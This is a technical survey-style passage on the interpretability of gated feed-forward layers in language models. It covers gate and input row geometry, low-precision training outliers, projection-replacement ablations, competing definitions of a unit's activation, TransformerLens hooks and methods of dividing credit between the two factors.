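A non-zero average causes larger errors in the formula, as one unit in OLMo-7B, an open model with SwiGLU layers, shows. The cosine between the unit's gate and input rows has an absolute value of 0.716. With signs chosen to make the cosine positive, the formula gives a probability of 0.38 that both dot products are positive and 0.12 that the gate is open while the input-row dot product is negative. When Gerstner and Schütze ran the model on about 20 million tokens for GLUScope, the gate was open with a negative input-row dot product in 67.7% of cases. They had expected the two dot products to have the same sign most of the time. A constant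 component of the residual stream along $g - u$ would be enough to produce this result, since it raises one dot product and lowers the other.

### The angle in trained models

Gerstner and Schütze computed the cosine between the gate row and the input row for every hidden unit in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In all of them, most cosines are close to zero, but nearly every layer has many outliers. The first layer differs considerably between models.

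The near-orthogonality of the two rows in a typical gated unit is well supported, because the measurement covers every unit and doesn't depend on a choice of text. It is less clear what this tells us about training, because two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. In OLMo-7B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. Rows that started out random and were never pushed to align would give much the same result. The measurement does rule out the idea that a typical gated unit is effectively an ungated unit with two copies of the same key.

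### Double checking

Gerstner and Schütze show that a unit's two rows can be orthogonal and still test for the same concept. Take $g = (1,0)$ and $u = (0,1)$, and let the direction $(1,1)$ represent a concept. Each row has a cosine of about 0.71 with the concept, so each is a partial test for it. They call this double checking. The unit is strongly positive only in the quadrant where both coordinates are positive, whereas it would be positive on the whole half-plane $x_1 > 0$ if both rows were $(1,0)$.

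The concept in this example lies exactly midway between the rows, the direction that such a unit matches best. Even so, the narrower region misses more inputs that contain the concept. Suppose the concept is present with strength 2, in noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. One row along the concept gives a positive dot product 98% of the time, while two orthogonal rows at 45 degrees to it are both positive only 85% of the time. Without the concept, the rates are 50% and 25%. A single row with a threshold set to pass 25% of inputs without the concept would detect 91% of those with it, which is better than the pair's 85%. OLMo's layers have no bias terms with which to set a threshold, so double checking can be seen as a partial substitute for a missing bias.

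The main examples come from the last few layers of OLMo-7B. To see what each row detects, Gerstner and Schütze compared it with the model's output embeddings and then looked at the texts that activated the unit most.

| Unit predicts | Gate row | Input row | Cosine between rows | Strongest positive example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "well" | "well" | "well" | 0.476 | "Oh", before ", well" |
| "these" | "today", "nowadays", and away from "these" | much the same | 0.499 | a sentence about how social media tools change |
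| "there" | "here", "therein" | "here", "in" | −0.027 | "here or" |

In the "these" example the unit seems to anticipate "these days", which would have been a plausible continuation, although the sentence actually ended there.

The first two units, "well" and "these", are weaker evidence than they seem because their cosines fall just inside the range of −0.5 to 0.5 that Gerstner and Schütze treat as roughly zero. The two rows in each unit are about 60 degrees apart, and a cosine of 0.476 is about 30 standard deviations from the average for random directions. By the isotropic formula, both dot products of the "well" unit are positive on 33% of inputs, compared with 25% for orthogonal rows. These rows overlap substantially but still differ, so their dot products are partly separate checks. Only the "there" unit has rows that are orthogonal in the sense of the two-dimensional example.

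### Units that test two concepts

Other units come closer to a real conjunction. One in layer 29 has a gate row that responds to names such as "Iran", "Kashmir" and "Ukraine" and an input row that responds mostly to male first names. It activates on "Muhammad", which fits both descriptions. Another, in layer 30, has a gate row for words like "officials" and "spokesman", while the negative side of its input row matches "reportedly" and "allegedly". It activates on "Philippines", and Gerstner and Schütze couldn't explain why.

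Cosine similarity can't distinguish units like these from double checkers. The rows of one unit in layer 25 are not very similar by cosine, yet both match words related to cities, and the unit activates on "Paris". Gerstner and Schütze interpret the rows as two largely independent checks that the text is about a city. In practice, we have to tell the two kinds of unit apart by reading lists of tokens, and the result depends on how broadly we define a concept. For example, "here, therein" and "here, in" could be one test for a place or tests for two aspects of it.

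Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the usefulness of double checking may explain why orthogonal rows are so frequent, but their case studies can't establish this or show how common double checking is. They chose the six main examples from units whose output vectors promote or suppress a small set of tokens, mostly taking those with the most concentrated effect. Such units make up about 0.5% of the units in OLMo-7B, and all six examples are in the last layers. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that this selection could be called cherry-picking. They chose the additional examples for what they call "not very systematic reasons" and examined most of them only briefly.

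The examples show that double checking occurs, so orthogonal rows do not prove that two conditions are unrelated. But the examples give almost no evidence of how many units in earlier layers double-check, and selecting units for concentrated outputs probably favours those with a single clear concept. A fairer test would draw units at random and check whether the texts with the highest $g \cdot x$ also have the highest $u \cdot x$ more often than the rows' cosine and the overall distribution of residual stream vectors would predict.

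### When the rows align

If the gate row and the input row are the same vector $g$, the unit has one key again. With $t = g \cdot x$, its activation is $\varphi(t)\,t$. For large positive $t$, this is close to $t^2$, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the activation.

The activation still grows quadratically when the rows are orthogonal, since doubling any input that opens the gate wide roughly quadruples the activation. For inputs of the same length, aligned rows give only twice the maximum activation of orthogonal rows. Alignment mainly affects how often extreme values occur. Suppose each dot product in a ReGLU unit follows a standard normal distribution. If the rows are identical, the activation exceeds 9 whenever the shared dot product $t$ exceeds 3, which happens on about one input in 740. If they are orthogonal, two independent dot products must be large together, which happens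 on about one input in 130,000.

This became a practical problem in low-precision training. In *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits and so covers only a limited range. The loss diverged after about 200 billion tokens, beyond the 100 billion at which earlier FP8 experiments had stopped. In one unit that produced extreme activations, the correlation between the two rows was low at first but rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion tokens, while the norms of both rows grew. Training stayed stable when the team kept the unit activations in a 16-bit format.

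The eventual fix was to rescale each unit's activation before rounding it to eight bits, then undo the scaling afterwards. The first factor can be multiplied into the unit's input row and the second into its output vector, so the layer still computes the same function, apart from rounding.

Fishman and colleagues also offered a theorem to explain the alignment. Training with weight decay penalises long weight vectors. Suppose that training has converged and that the gate's sigmoid is flat on every training input, because $g \cdot x$ is always far from zero. The conditions for convergence then reduce to

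$$u = A g, \qquad g = A u$$

where $A$ is a symmetric matrix that depends on the training inputs. They conclude that $u = g$ or $u = -g$. They observed the opposite case too, which the sign symmetry makes equivalent to the first.

Weight decay allows the two rows to align but doesn't force them to. The equations give $g = A^2 g$, so $g$ can be the sum of a part that $A$ leaves unchanged and a part that it reverses. The rows are equal or opposite only if one of those parts is zero. For example, if $A$ is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1, then $g = (1,1)$ and $u = (1,-1)$ satisfy both equations and are orthogonal.

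The assumption about the gate is also strong. In the outlier unit, $|g \cdot x|$ exceeded 1 on 99% of tokens, but there is no reason to expect this of every unit. Both points help explain why the rows measured in trained models, including the released Llama-2-7B, are still mostly orthogonal despite the theorem.

Later work supports the link between alignment and outliers. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models in a 4-bit format and tracked the average size of the cosine between the two rows. This average rose steadily throughout training and was higher in a Qwen model than in a model with linear attention, which had fewer outliers. The comparison shows only a correlation, since the two architectures differ in other ways, and Dong and colleagues attribute the gap in outliers to smaller attention activations. The average could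 also rise while most pairs of rows stay close to orthogonal.

Other researchers have changed the gate instead. *PowLU* (2026) replaces SwiGLU with an activation function designed to avoid quadratic amplification, and reports fewer sudden jumps in the loss. According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), a sigmoid gate, which can't exceed 1, produces much smaller outliers than SwiGLU. In the same paper, clipping outliers at 100 or below made training diverge early, so at least some of them appear to be useful.

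Models can learn to do without the unbounded gate, though. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* trained models with a gate that closes again beyond a peak, and they reached a similar loss. Removing the large gate values from an already trained SwiGLU model raised its loss, and capping them did less harm. The paper explains that training adapts the layer to whatever shape of gate it has. A strong match therefore produces a large activation in a SwiGLU unit partly because of the gate's shape, so the activation's size is a poor guide to how closely the input fits the pattern.

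## What happens when one of the two projections is replaced?

Training can adapt a gated layer to a gate with a different shape. Some researchers have gone further by replacing one of the two projections, or changing its input, and training a model from scratch. If the model does well without a projection, the rest of the network can make up for its absence. If the model does badly, the tasks it fails may show what the projection contributed.

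### A table in place of the input projection

STEM replaces the input projection with a table. Each modified layer stores one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, with one number per hidden unit. The layer looks up the row for the current token $t$ and uses its numbers in place of $u_i \cdot x$. The unit activation becomes

$$a_i(x,t) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\; T_i[t]$$

where $T_i[t]$ is the table's number for unit $i$ and token $t$. For the token "bank", that number is the same whether the text is about rivers or money, so the context can affect the unit only through the gate.

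Sadhukhan and colleagues tested the design on models with about 350 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. They modified a third of the feed-forward layers, at regular intervals, and averaged accuracy over eight tests of common-sense reasoning. They also tried replacing the gate projection with the table, and keeping the input projection but adding the table's number to its output.

| Version | Total parameters | Average accuracy |
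|---|---|---|
| Standard SwiGLU | 0.37 billion | 49.72 |
| Table replaces input projection | 1.14 billion | 50.90 |
| Table replaces gate projection | 1.14 billion | 49.10 |
| Table added to input projection | 1.21 billion | 50.60 |

The version with the input projection replaced had its largest leads over the version with the gate projection replaced on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text (52.4 against 43.6), and on the easy half of a science exam (63.0 against 54.6). The version with the gate projection replaced scored higher on three of the eight tests, though. With 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, replacing the input projection raised the average score from 55.82 to 56.63, but there was no version with the gate projection replaced at that size.

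Sadhukhan and colleagues put this down to the gate's dependence on context, but the algebra suggests a simpler account. With the table in the gate's place, the activation is

$$a_i(x,t) = \mathrm{SiLU}(T_i[t])\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

Both versions now have one projection of the context and one number that depends on the token. The first version applies SiLU to the projection, while the second applies it to the table's number, where it does little except stop that number from falling below −0.278. For a given token, the second version is therefore a fixed matrix applied to $x$. The ablation shows that a projection of the context works better with an activation function than without one, but it can't show that the gate rows and the input rows had different jobs in the original layer, because once we remove either set, the remaining rows can learn whatever job is useful.

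The successful version is also close to an ungated layer. Its gate rows act as the keys, and the current token rescales the values. The layer works without any input rows, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's interpretation that the input projection generates the address.

The gain over the standard model need not come from removing the input projection either. The modified models have three times as many parameters in total, although they use slightly fewer for each token, and adding the token table while keeping the projection gave about three quarters of the improvement. Separately, in *MoME*, Li, Sigal and Liao (2026) retrained STEM with half the layers modified and compared it with a model that has token tables in its attention layers, where they add to the vectors that attention passes between positions. The results table gives the loss on held-out text in bits per byte (lower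 is better), with the size of the token tables in brackets.

| Model | Training tokens | Standard | STEM | Tables in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 5 billion | 0.8852 | 0.8633 (755M) | 0.8620 (95M) |
| 350M | 20 billion | 0.7750 | 0.7697 (1,342M) | 0.7651 (168M) |
| 0.6B | 20 billion | 0.7594 | 0.7564 (1,409M) | 0.7427 (470M) |

STEM beat the standard model each time, so the improvement was replicated outside the original team. But adding much smaller tables to attention worked even better, with both feed-forward projections left in place. The gain most likely comes from the extra lookup capacity.

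Sadhukhan and colleagues tested what the tables contain by replacing rows in a STEM model. They gave it the prompt "The capital of Spain is" and, in every modified layer, replaced the table row for "Spain" with the row for "Germany". The prompt stayed the same, but the most likely next word changed from Madrid to Berlin. Replacing the rows for the United States with California's produced a paragraph about Sacramento. These are individual examples, without a success rate. They show that the tables carry information about the token that can override its ordinary embedding. A table indexed by token can hardly carry anything else, so the swaps don't show whether a standard input projection carries the same information.

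### Feed-forward layers that see only the token

MemoryLLM takes the context away from both projections. Its feed-forward layers read the current token's embedding instead of the residual stream, and attention runs alongside them:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(x_\ell) + \mathrm{FF}_\ell(x_0)$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $x_0$ is the token's embedding, which each feed-forward layer normalises in its own way. The layer still has a gate and an input projection, but its output depends only on the token. After training, one can compute and store that output for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary.

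This gives the key-value reading a finite list of queries. Geva and colleagues had to search training text for passages that activated a key, but here we can run the whole vocabulary through the layer and record which keys each token uses. Jaiswal and colleagues did this for a model with about 1 billion parameters and grouped the tokens by their coefficients. In the first layer, they found clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places. The clustering remained strong in later layers, though it was slightly weaker in the middle ones.

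We should expect some of this clustering whatever the layer has learned, because tokens with related meanings already have similar embeddings and a smooth function gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Running the same analysis on a layer with random weights would show how much of the clustering comes from training.

Jaiswal and colleagues also multiplied the output of all the feed-forward layers by a factor between 0.5 and 1, to see which abilities depended on them. At 0.5, accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, fell from 36% to 11%, and accuracy on the easy science questions fell from 52% to 32%. Accuracy fell much less on the tests they class as reasoning. They conclude that the layers matter more for recalling facts than for reasoning.

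Two of the four reasoning tests can't support that conclusion, however, because accuracy on them had almost no room to fall. The model began at 52% on Winogrande, where guessing gives 50%, and at 62% on BoolQ, where always answering "yes" gives about the same. PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, is better evidence because accuracy began at 70%, well above the 50% from guessing, and fell only to 68%.

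Removing the context raises perplexity when models of the same total size are compared. After 50 billion training tokens, a MemoryLLM with 737 million parameters had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for a standard model. MemoryLLM compares better if we leave out its feed-forward weights, which the stored outputs replace. It then has 245 million parameters and a lower perplexity than a standard model with 265 million, which scored 23.2.

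Jaiswal and colleagues narrowed the gap with a hybrid, Flex-MemoryLLM, which moves some of the feed-forward parameters into a linear map applied to the residual stream. At about 1.2 billion parameters and 150 billion training tokens, the version with the largest map came close to the standard model. Its feed-forward layers apply no nonlinear function to the context, so attention must be able to supply most of the nonlinearity needed. This makes the STEM ablation harder to interpret, because in that ablation a layer that was linear in the context did worse than the standard layer.

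Most of the same team then returned to ordinary feed-forward layers in *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026), adding a set of token tables beside them and a small router in each layer to set how much of each table to use. They argue that a feed-forward layer can't easily distinguish tokens such as "1847" and "1851" when the surrounding text is the same, because the residual stream is then nearly the same for both. If two inputs are a distance $\delta$ apart and the layer can stretch distances by at most a factor $L$, its outputs are at most $L\delta$ apart, a limit that doesn't apply to a table. This would explain why token tables help in so many places, and the explanation doesn't depend on which projection, if any, the table replaces.

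### A gate that selects a few linear units

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, keeps both projections but makes the gate a hard selector. The layer, called sgatlin, scores a very large number of hidden units, keeps the few with the highest scores and ignores the rest. Each selected unit is linear: it takes the dot product of its input row with $x$, multiplies it by the score and adds that multiple of its output vector. The score itself is a linear function of $x$, so we can write it as $g_i \cdot x$, and the layer becomes

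$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} (g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

This is a bilinear layer that uses only the units with the largest gate dot products. Selecting these units is its only nonlinearity apart from the product.

Scoring every unit separately would be slow, so each gate row is the sum of two vectors, one from each of two short, shared lists. In the model with 1.2 billion parameters, a layer has 16 groups of 5,776 units, and 152 dot products are enough to find the top eight in a group. The layer uses 128 of its roughly 92,000 units for each token. A SwiGLU layer of the same width in this experiment has 1,536 units and computes all of them.

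Schug compared the designs at four training budgets, from $10^{17}$ to $6 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. For each budget and each type of layer, Schug trained models of several sizes on as many tokens as the budget allowed, then compared the best ones. Sgatlin had lower perplexity than SwiGLU across the budgets. The learning rate and related settings came from a search on a SwiGLU model, which if anything favoured SwiGLU. But sgatlin stores far more parameters for the same computation. The number of operations is also a poor guide to training time, because current chips run dense layers much more efficiently.

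At the largest budget, sgatlin's perplexity rose from 18.19 with linear units to 20.64 when Schug applied SiLU to each selected unit's $u_i \cdot x$, to 20.84 with GELU and to 21.09 with ReLU. This is probably because the selected scores are mostly positive, so the sign of the activation has to come from the input row. An activation function on that branch removes nearly all the negative values, so the unit can add its output vector but hardly ever subtract it.

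For the factual-recall study, Schug trained a four-layer sgatlin model on simple children's stories and collected pairs of nouns and adjectives that often occur together, as in "The turtle was slow". The model read a prompt such as "The turtle was", but with the gate scores it would have had for a different noun. Those scores determine which units take part and how strongly, while the residual stream that the input rows read still comes from the original prompt, at least in the first layer that Schug altered. To measure the effect, let $m$ be the model's preference for the original adjective over the other noun's adjective. The normalised effect is

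$$\frac{m_{\text{swapped}} - m_{\text{original}}}{m_{\text{other}} - m_{\text{original}}}$$

which is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the model responds as though it had read the other noun.

The effects were moderate. They were stronger when Schug swapped the scores at the noun than at the final word of the prompt, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact as soon as it processes the noun. Swapping the scores in the second layer had the largest effect of any single layer, but swapping them in all four layers had a much larger effect. The choice of units therefore carries part of the fact. We don't know how much the linear branch carries. Finding out would require keeping the original scores and swapping the values of $u_i \cdot x$.

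### From redesigned layers to standard ones

These designs suggest that a standard gate chooses the units and the input projection supplies the content, but that content differs between designs. In STEM, the linear branch carries only the identity of the token, and the model improves. In sgatlin, the same branch reads the whole residual stream and supplies the sign of every activation. Both arrangements can work, but a standard SwiGLU layer can't be using both in full.

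*SGA-Sparse* (Yin and Li, 2026) gives more direct evidence by comparing the branches before and after training a model to rely on one of them. Yin and Li took a released Llama model with 3 billion parameters and kept only 15% of the units in each feed-forward layer for each token. One version kept the units with the largest absolute gate values, and the other kept those with the largest absolute input-row dot products, $|u_i \cdot x|$. With the model's weights unchanged, average accuracy was 9.8 points higher when units were chosen by the input-row dot product. Choosing by gate value misses units in which a large $u_i \cdot x$ makes up for a small gate value.

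Yin and Li then trained all the weights with the selection in place. After about 2.5 billion tokens the gate had overtaken the input row as a selector, and after 10 billion it led by 1.5 points, averaged over four runs. When they kept 25% of the units instead, the gate started 12.9 points behind and training closed the gap. So training can make the gate the better selector, though it wasn't the better one in the released model.

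A model trained around a fixed branch can reorganise the remaining one in the same way, so its success shows only that a division of labour is possible. To find out whether standard layers use STEM's division, we would have to test a trained model without changing its weights. We could replace each $u_i \cdot x$ with its average over all occurrences of the current token, measure the rise in loss, and then do the same for the gate values. If the input projection mostly carries the token's identity, the first replacement should raise the loss much less than the second.

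## Which number counts as a gated unit's activation?

Yin and Li selected units by two different numbers, the gate value and the input-row dot product. Papers on gated models use "activation" to mean either of these numbers or one of several others.

Three invented SwiGLU units show how much the candidate numbers can differ. P's gate is wide open, but its input-row dot product is close to zero. Q's gate is barely open. R's gate is closed, and its input-row dot product is large and negative. A unit's contribution is the vector it adds to the residual stream, which has length $|a|\,\lVert v \rVert$.

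| Number | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate dot product | 4 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Gate value | 3.93 | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| Input-row dot product | 0.1 | 6 | −8 |
| Unit activation | 0.39 | 1.87 | 2.15 |
| Length of output vector | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Length of contribution | 0.39 | 0.93 | 2.15 |

Ranking the units by gate value gives P, Q, R, and ranking them by contribution reverses the order. A researcher who calls a unit active only when its gate is open would class R as inactive, although R changes the residual stream most. If the three output vectors are orthogonal and we keep only P, the error vector is 99% as long as the original output, compared with 43% if we keep only R. R is an extreme case, and we would need data to know how often real units resemble it.

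### What each number measures

The gate dot product and the gate value show whether a unit's gate is open and how far. They give the same yes-or-no count in a SwiGLU layer because SiLU keeps the sign of its input. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that computing the gate values takes about a third of a feed-forward layer's work, while computing the products takes over two thirds. Some methods that speed up a model by skipping units therefore use only the gate value to decide which units to skip. But the gate value leaves out the size and sign that the input row contributes to the product.

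The input-row dot product gives that amount and sign but leaves out the gate. MemoryLLM treats it as the importance score of a memory entry. Few studies use it alone as the activation, and even a large value contributes little to the layer's output if the gate value is close to zero.

A unit's activation is the product of its two factors, and the unit adds exactly that multiple of its output vector. Szatkowski and colleagues set the smallest entries of the layer's input, gate values or products to zero in Gemma 3 models and measured the loss of accuracy. The models tolerated the most zeros in the products, and no more in the gate values than in the raw input. So the product is a better guide than the gate value to which units a model can do without on a given token.

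Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also use the product. They looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked the units by their effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activation. About 200 units were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference. They needed roughly 100 times as many coordinates when they used the layer's output instead of the hidden units.

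The unit activation still leaves out the output vector. The length of the contribution includes the vector's length but not its direction, so two long contributions can cancel. To explain a particular prediction, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, score each unit by

$$\varphi(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)\,(v \cdot t)$$

where $t$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of a chosen token. For units in earlier layers, they carry $t$ back through the later layers, so that it includes indirect effects.

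They compared this score with simpler ones on factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ranked the model's parts by each score, kept only the top-ranked parts, and measured how much of the answer's probability came back, averaged over different cut-offs. Their score reached 124. A value above 100 means that removing unhelpful parts raised the probability beyond its original level. Ranking by the length of the contribution reached 67, and ranking units by activation strength reached 28, the same as a random ranking. However, the activation ranking covered only hidden units, so leaving out attention heads may explain much of its failure.

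### Why sizes are not comparable across units

We can rescale a unit's input row and output vector without changing the layer's output, but this changes the unit's activation. If we multiply P's input row by 10 and divide its output vector by 10, the input-row dot product becomes 1, the output vector's length becomes 0.1 and the activation becomes 3.93. P now has the largest activation of the three units, but the length of its contribution is still 0.39.

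Multiplying the input row $u$ by a factor $c$ and dividing the output vector $v$ by $c$ changes the activation from $a$ to $c\,a$, but leaves the unit's contribution to the layer's output, $a\,v$, unchanged. Training may favour some values of $c$. For example, a penalty on squared weights favours making the input row and output vector equally long, since that minimises $c^2\lVert u \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2/c^2$. However, this shared length still differs from unit to unit.

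This makes a single threshold on unit activations arbitrary, because "above 1" means something different for every unit. It also affects the ranking used by Szatkowski and colleagues, which was based on the size of the product and ignored the length of the output vector. They might have been able to remove even more units if they had ranked them by contribution.

The simplest remedy is to rescale every unit so that its output vector has length 1. The absolute value of the activation is then the length of the unit's contribution. Some models, such as Gemma 2, normalise the layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so in those models we have to measure contributions after that step.

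Comparisons within one unit don't need this correction. A positive $c$ multiplies all of a unit's activations equally, so the texts that activate it most stay the same. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues could compare one unit's activation across several answers to a question.

The gate value of a SwiGLU unit doesn't change under the rescaling, but it still doesn't measure importance, as P shows. In a ReGLU unit, even the gate value has an arbitrary size, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(ct) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ for positive $c$, so we can also move a factor between the gate row and the input row.

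### Counting how often a unit is active

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, count a gated unit as active when its gate value exceeds zero. Their formula for the layer includes both projections, but their definition of "activated" uses only the output of the activation function. In a SwiGLU model such as Llama 2, this is equivalent to $g \cdot x > 0$.

They used the count to find units that respond to particular languages. For each unit they measured the share of tokens with an open gate in each of up to seven languages, using 100 million tokens per language. They scaled these shares to sum to one, which gives $p_1, p_2, \dots$, and computed the entropy

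$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

A low entropy means the gate opens mostly for one or two languages. The selected units were the 1% with the lowest entropy, excluding those whose gates rarely opened for any language.

The units they found affect the model's answers. GPT-4 graded the Chinese answers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 4.30 out of 10 before the intervention, 2.46 when the team switched off the units for Chinese, and 4.18 when they switched off random units instead. The effect was less selective between related languages, since switching off the French units also lowered the Spanish grade from 3.51 to 2.29.

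A gate count can still miss units that have opposite effects in two languages. For example, a unit's gate might open on 60% of tokens in both French and Spanish, while its input-row dot product is positive in French and negative in Spanish. When the gate is open, the unit adds its output vector in French and subtracts it in Spanish. The gate count is the same for both languages, so it doesn't show that the unit is specific to either.

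Tang and colleagues also tried average activation values instead of rates, and the resulting units interfered more with other languages. Averages are more sensitive than rates to a few extreme values. A SiLU gate value can also average below zero, and then dividing by the sum over languages no longer gives a probability distribution. The scaling problem can't explain the extra interference, because that division cancels any constant factor.

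Later work still uses this count. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) defines neurons as the outputs of the activation function, so it still uses the gate value. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) states the condition as a "neuron activation" above zero, which could mean either the gate value or the product.

The choice between the product and the gate matters because the sign of the product is partly a convention. Suppose a unit's product is positive on 90% of tokens in one language and on 10% in each of six others. The entropy is 1.39, well below the maximum of 1.95 for seven languages. If we negate the input row and the output vector, the model is the same, but the rates become 10% and 90%. The entropy rises to 1.85, and the unit goes from looking clearly specific to looking nearly neutral. The gate count doesn't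 change, because the gate row is left alone.

Choi and colleagues (2024) generated separate automated descriptions for the positive and negative activations of units in Llama 3.1. Arora and colleagues used these descriptions in an experiment that asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Unit 8079 in layer 23 had a strong effect through its negative activations, which the description linked to the word "is" in text about state capitals. A count of positive products would have classed the unit as inactive on these questions, even though multiplying its activation by factors between 0 and 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

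The same study shows that a unit can activate strongly and often without being relevant. Arora and colleagues manually removed 12 units that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions, because these revealed little about any particular task. For counts based on the product, it is safer to use the size of the contribution or, like Gerstner and Schütze, to record the four sign combinations separately. Either way, the result depends on the threshold chosen.

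### Finding the numbers in TransformerLens

Version 3 of TransformerLens renamed its hooks, the points at which a user can read or change an intermediate number. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_mlp module* gives the correspondence for gated layers:

| Number | Older name | Name in version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate dot product | `hook_pre` | `gate.hook_out` |
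| Gate value | none | none |
| Input-row dot product | `hook_pre_linear` | `in.hook_out` |
| Unit activation | `hook_post` | `out.hook_in` |

The gate value is the activation function applied to `hook_pre`. A single unit's contribution is its entry in `hook_post` multiplied by its output vector. The layer's `hook_out` returns the sum of all the contributions, which can't be separated without the individual activations.

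Code that handles both gated and ungated layers can read the wrong value from `mlp.in.hook_out`. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the general description of the library's layers, equates this hook with `hook_pre`. That is correct for an ungated layer, but in a gated layer `mlp.in.hook_out` returns the input row's dot product.

The inner hooks also don't fire by default. Unless the user turns on compatibility mode with processed weights, the library runs the feed-forward layer as a single block, and only its input and output hooks fire. According to TransformerLens, the older loader processed the weights automatically, while version 3 keeps the original ones.

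Part of that processing moves the scale factors of the preceding normalisation into the rows that read from it. If $\gamma$ is the vector of scale factors and $z$ is the normalised input before scaling, then

$$g \cdot (\gamma \odot z) = (\gamma \odot g) \cdot z$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The dot products, and therefore the activations, stay the same. But the rows themselves change, so the cosine between a gate row and an input row can differ between the original and the processed weights.

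### Setting a number to zero or to its average

In a SwiGLU layer without biases, setting any of the first four candidates to zero makes the unit's output zero. The product is zero if either factor is zero, and a zero gate dot product makes the gate factor zero because $\mathrm{SiLU}(0) = 0$. Tang and colleagues therefore tested whole units in their experiment, even though they selected them by the gate alone.

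The original GLU and gpt-oss are exceptions. In the original GLU, a gate dot product of zero gives a gate value of 0.5, so the unit still passes half of its input-row dot product. In gpt-oss, setting the input-row dot product and its bias to zero leaves the added constant, so the unit stays on.

Setting the gate value, the input-row dot product or their product to zero removes the unit's contribution, but fixing each at its average has a different effect. Fixing the gate value makes the unit a linear function of the input. Fixing the input-row dot product leaves an ungated unit whose key is the gate row. Only fixing the product makes the contribution constant. The average product can also differ from the product of the averages. Suppose a ReGLU unit has a gate value of 2 and an input-row dot product of 3 on half of all tokens, and 0 and −1 on the other half. The product averages 3, but each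 factor averages 1, so the product of the averages is 1.

Amplifying a unit also requires choosing which number to increase. Doubling the gate value or the input-row dot product doubles the contribution, but doubling the gate dot product does not. Going from 2 to 4 multiplies the gate value by 2.23, and going from −1 to −2 changes it from −0.27 to −0.24. Raising the gate value also doesn't always promote what the output vector represents. If $u \cdot x = -3$, raising the gate value from 1 to 2 changes the unit's contribution from −3 to −6 times its output vector.

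### Dividing credit between the two factors

We can estimate a unit's effect on a prediction without splitting the product. For a unit with activation $a$ and a score $m$ that we want to explain, the unit's credit is $a \cdot \partial m/\partial a$, a first-order estimate of what the activation contributes to the score. Rescaling the unit by a factor $c$ doesn't change its credit, because the activation is multiplied by $c$ and the gradient is divided by $c$. We have to split the product only when we trace the credit further back, to whatever produced the two dot products.

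Write the input as a sum of parts, $x = \sum_k f_k$, with one part for each earlier unit or attention head. A family of rules gives part $k$ the credit

$$c_k = a(x)\left[\mu\,\frac{u \cdot f_k}{u \cdot x} + (1-\mu)\,\frac{g \cdot f_k}{g \cdot x}\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the share that goes through the input row. The credits add up to the unit activation whatever $\mu$ is, so the requirement that they add up can't tell us which value to use.

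With $\mu = 1$, the input row receives all of the credit. This rule comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output score back through a network while keeping the total constant. Arras and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, derive it from a Taylor expansion for the gates of a recurrent network, and note that a rule giving half to each factor has no such derivation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that treating the gate as a constant when computing gradients gives the same result.

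With $\mu = 1/2$, each factor receives half the credit. *MambaLRP* (2024) uses this rule for the multiplicative gates in another type of language model. Arora and colleagues use it for SwiGLU and hold the sigmoid inside SiLU constant, which makes the layer bilinear. Gradient times input would then double the credit at every gated layer, making it 1,024 times too large on a path through ten such layers. Halving the gradient at each multiplication restores the correct total.

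The earlier unit with $g = (1,0)$ and $u = (0,1)$ shows the difference. Its activation on the input $(2,1)$ is 1.76. The part $(2,0)$ determines the gate value, and $(0,1)$ determines the input-row dot product.

| Method | Credit to $(2,0)$ | Credit to $(0,1)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the input row | 0 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Half to each | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.76 |
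| Gradient times input, sigmoid held constant | 1.76 | 1.76 | 3.52 |
| Drop in activation if we remove the part | 1.76 | 1.76 | 3.52 |

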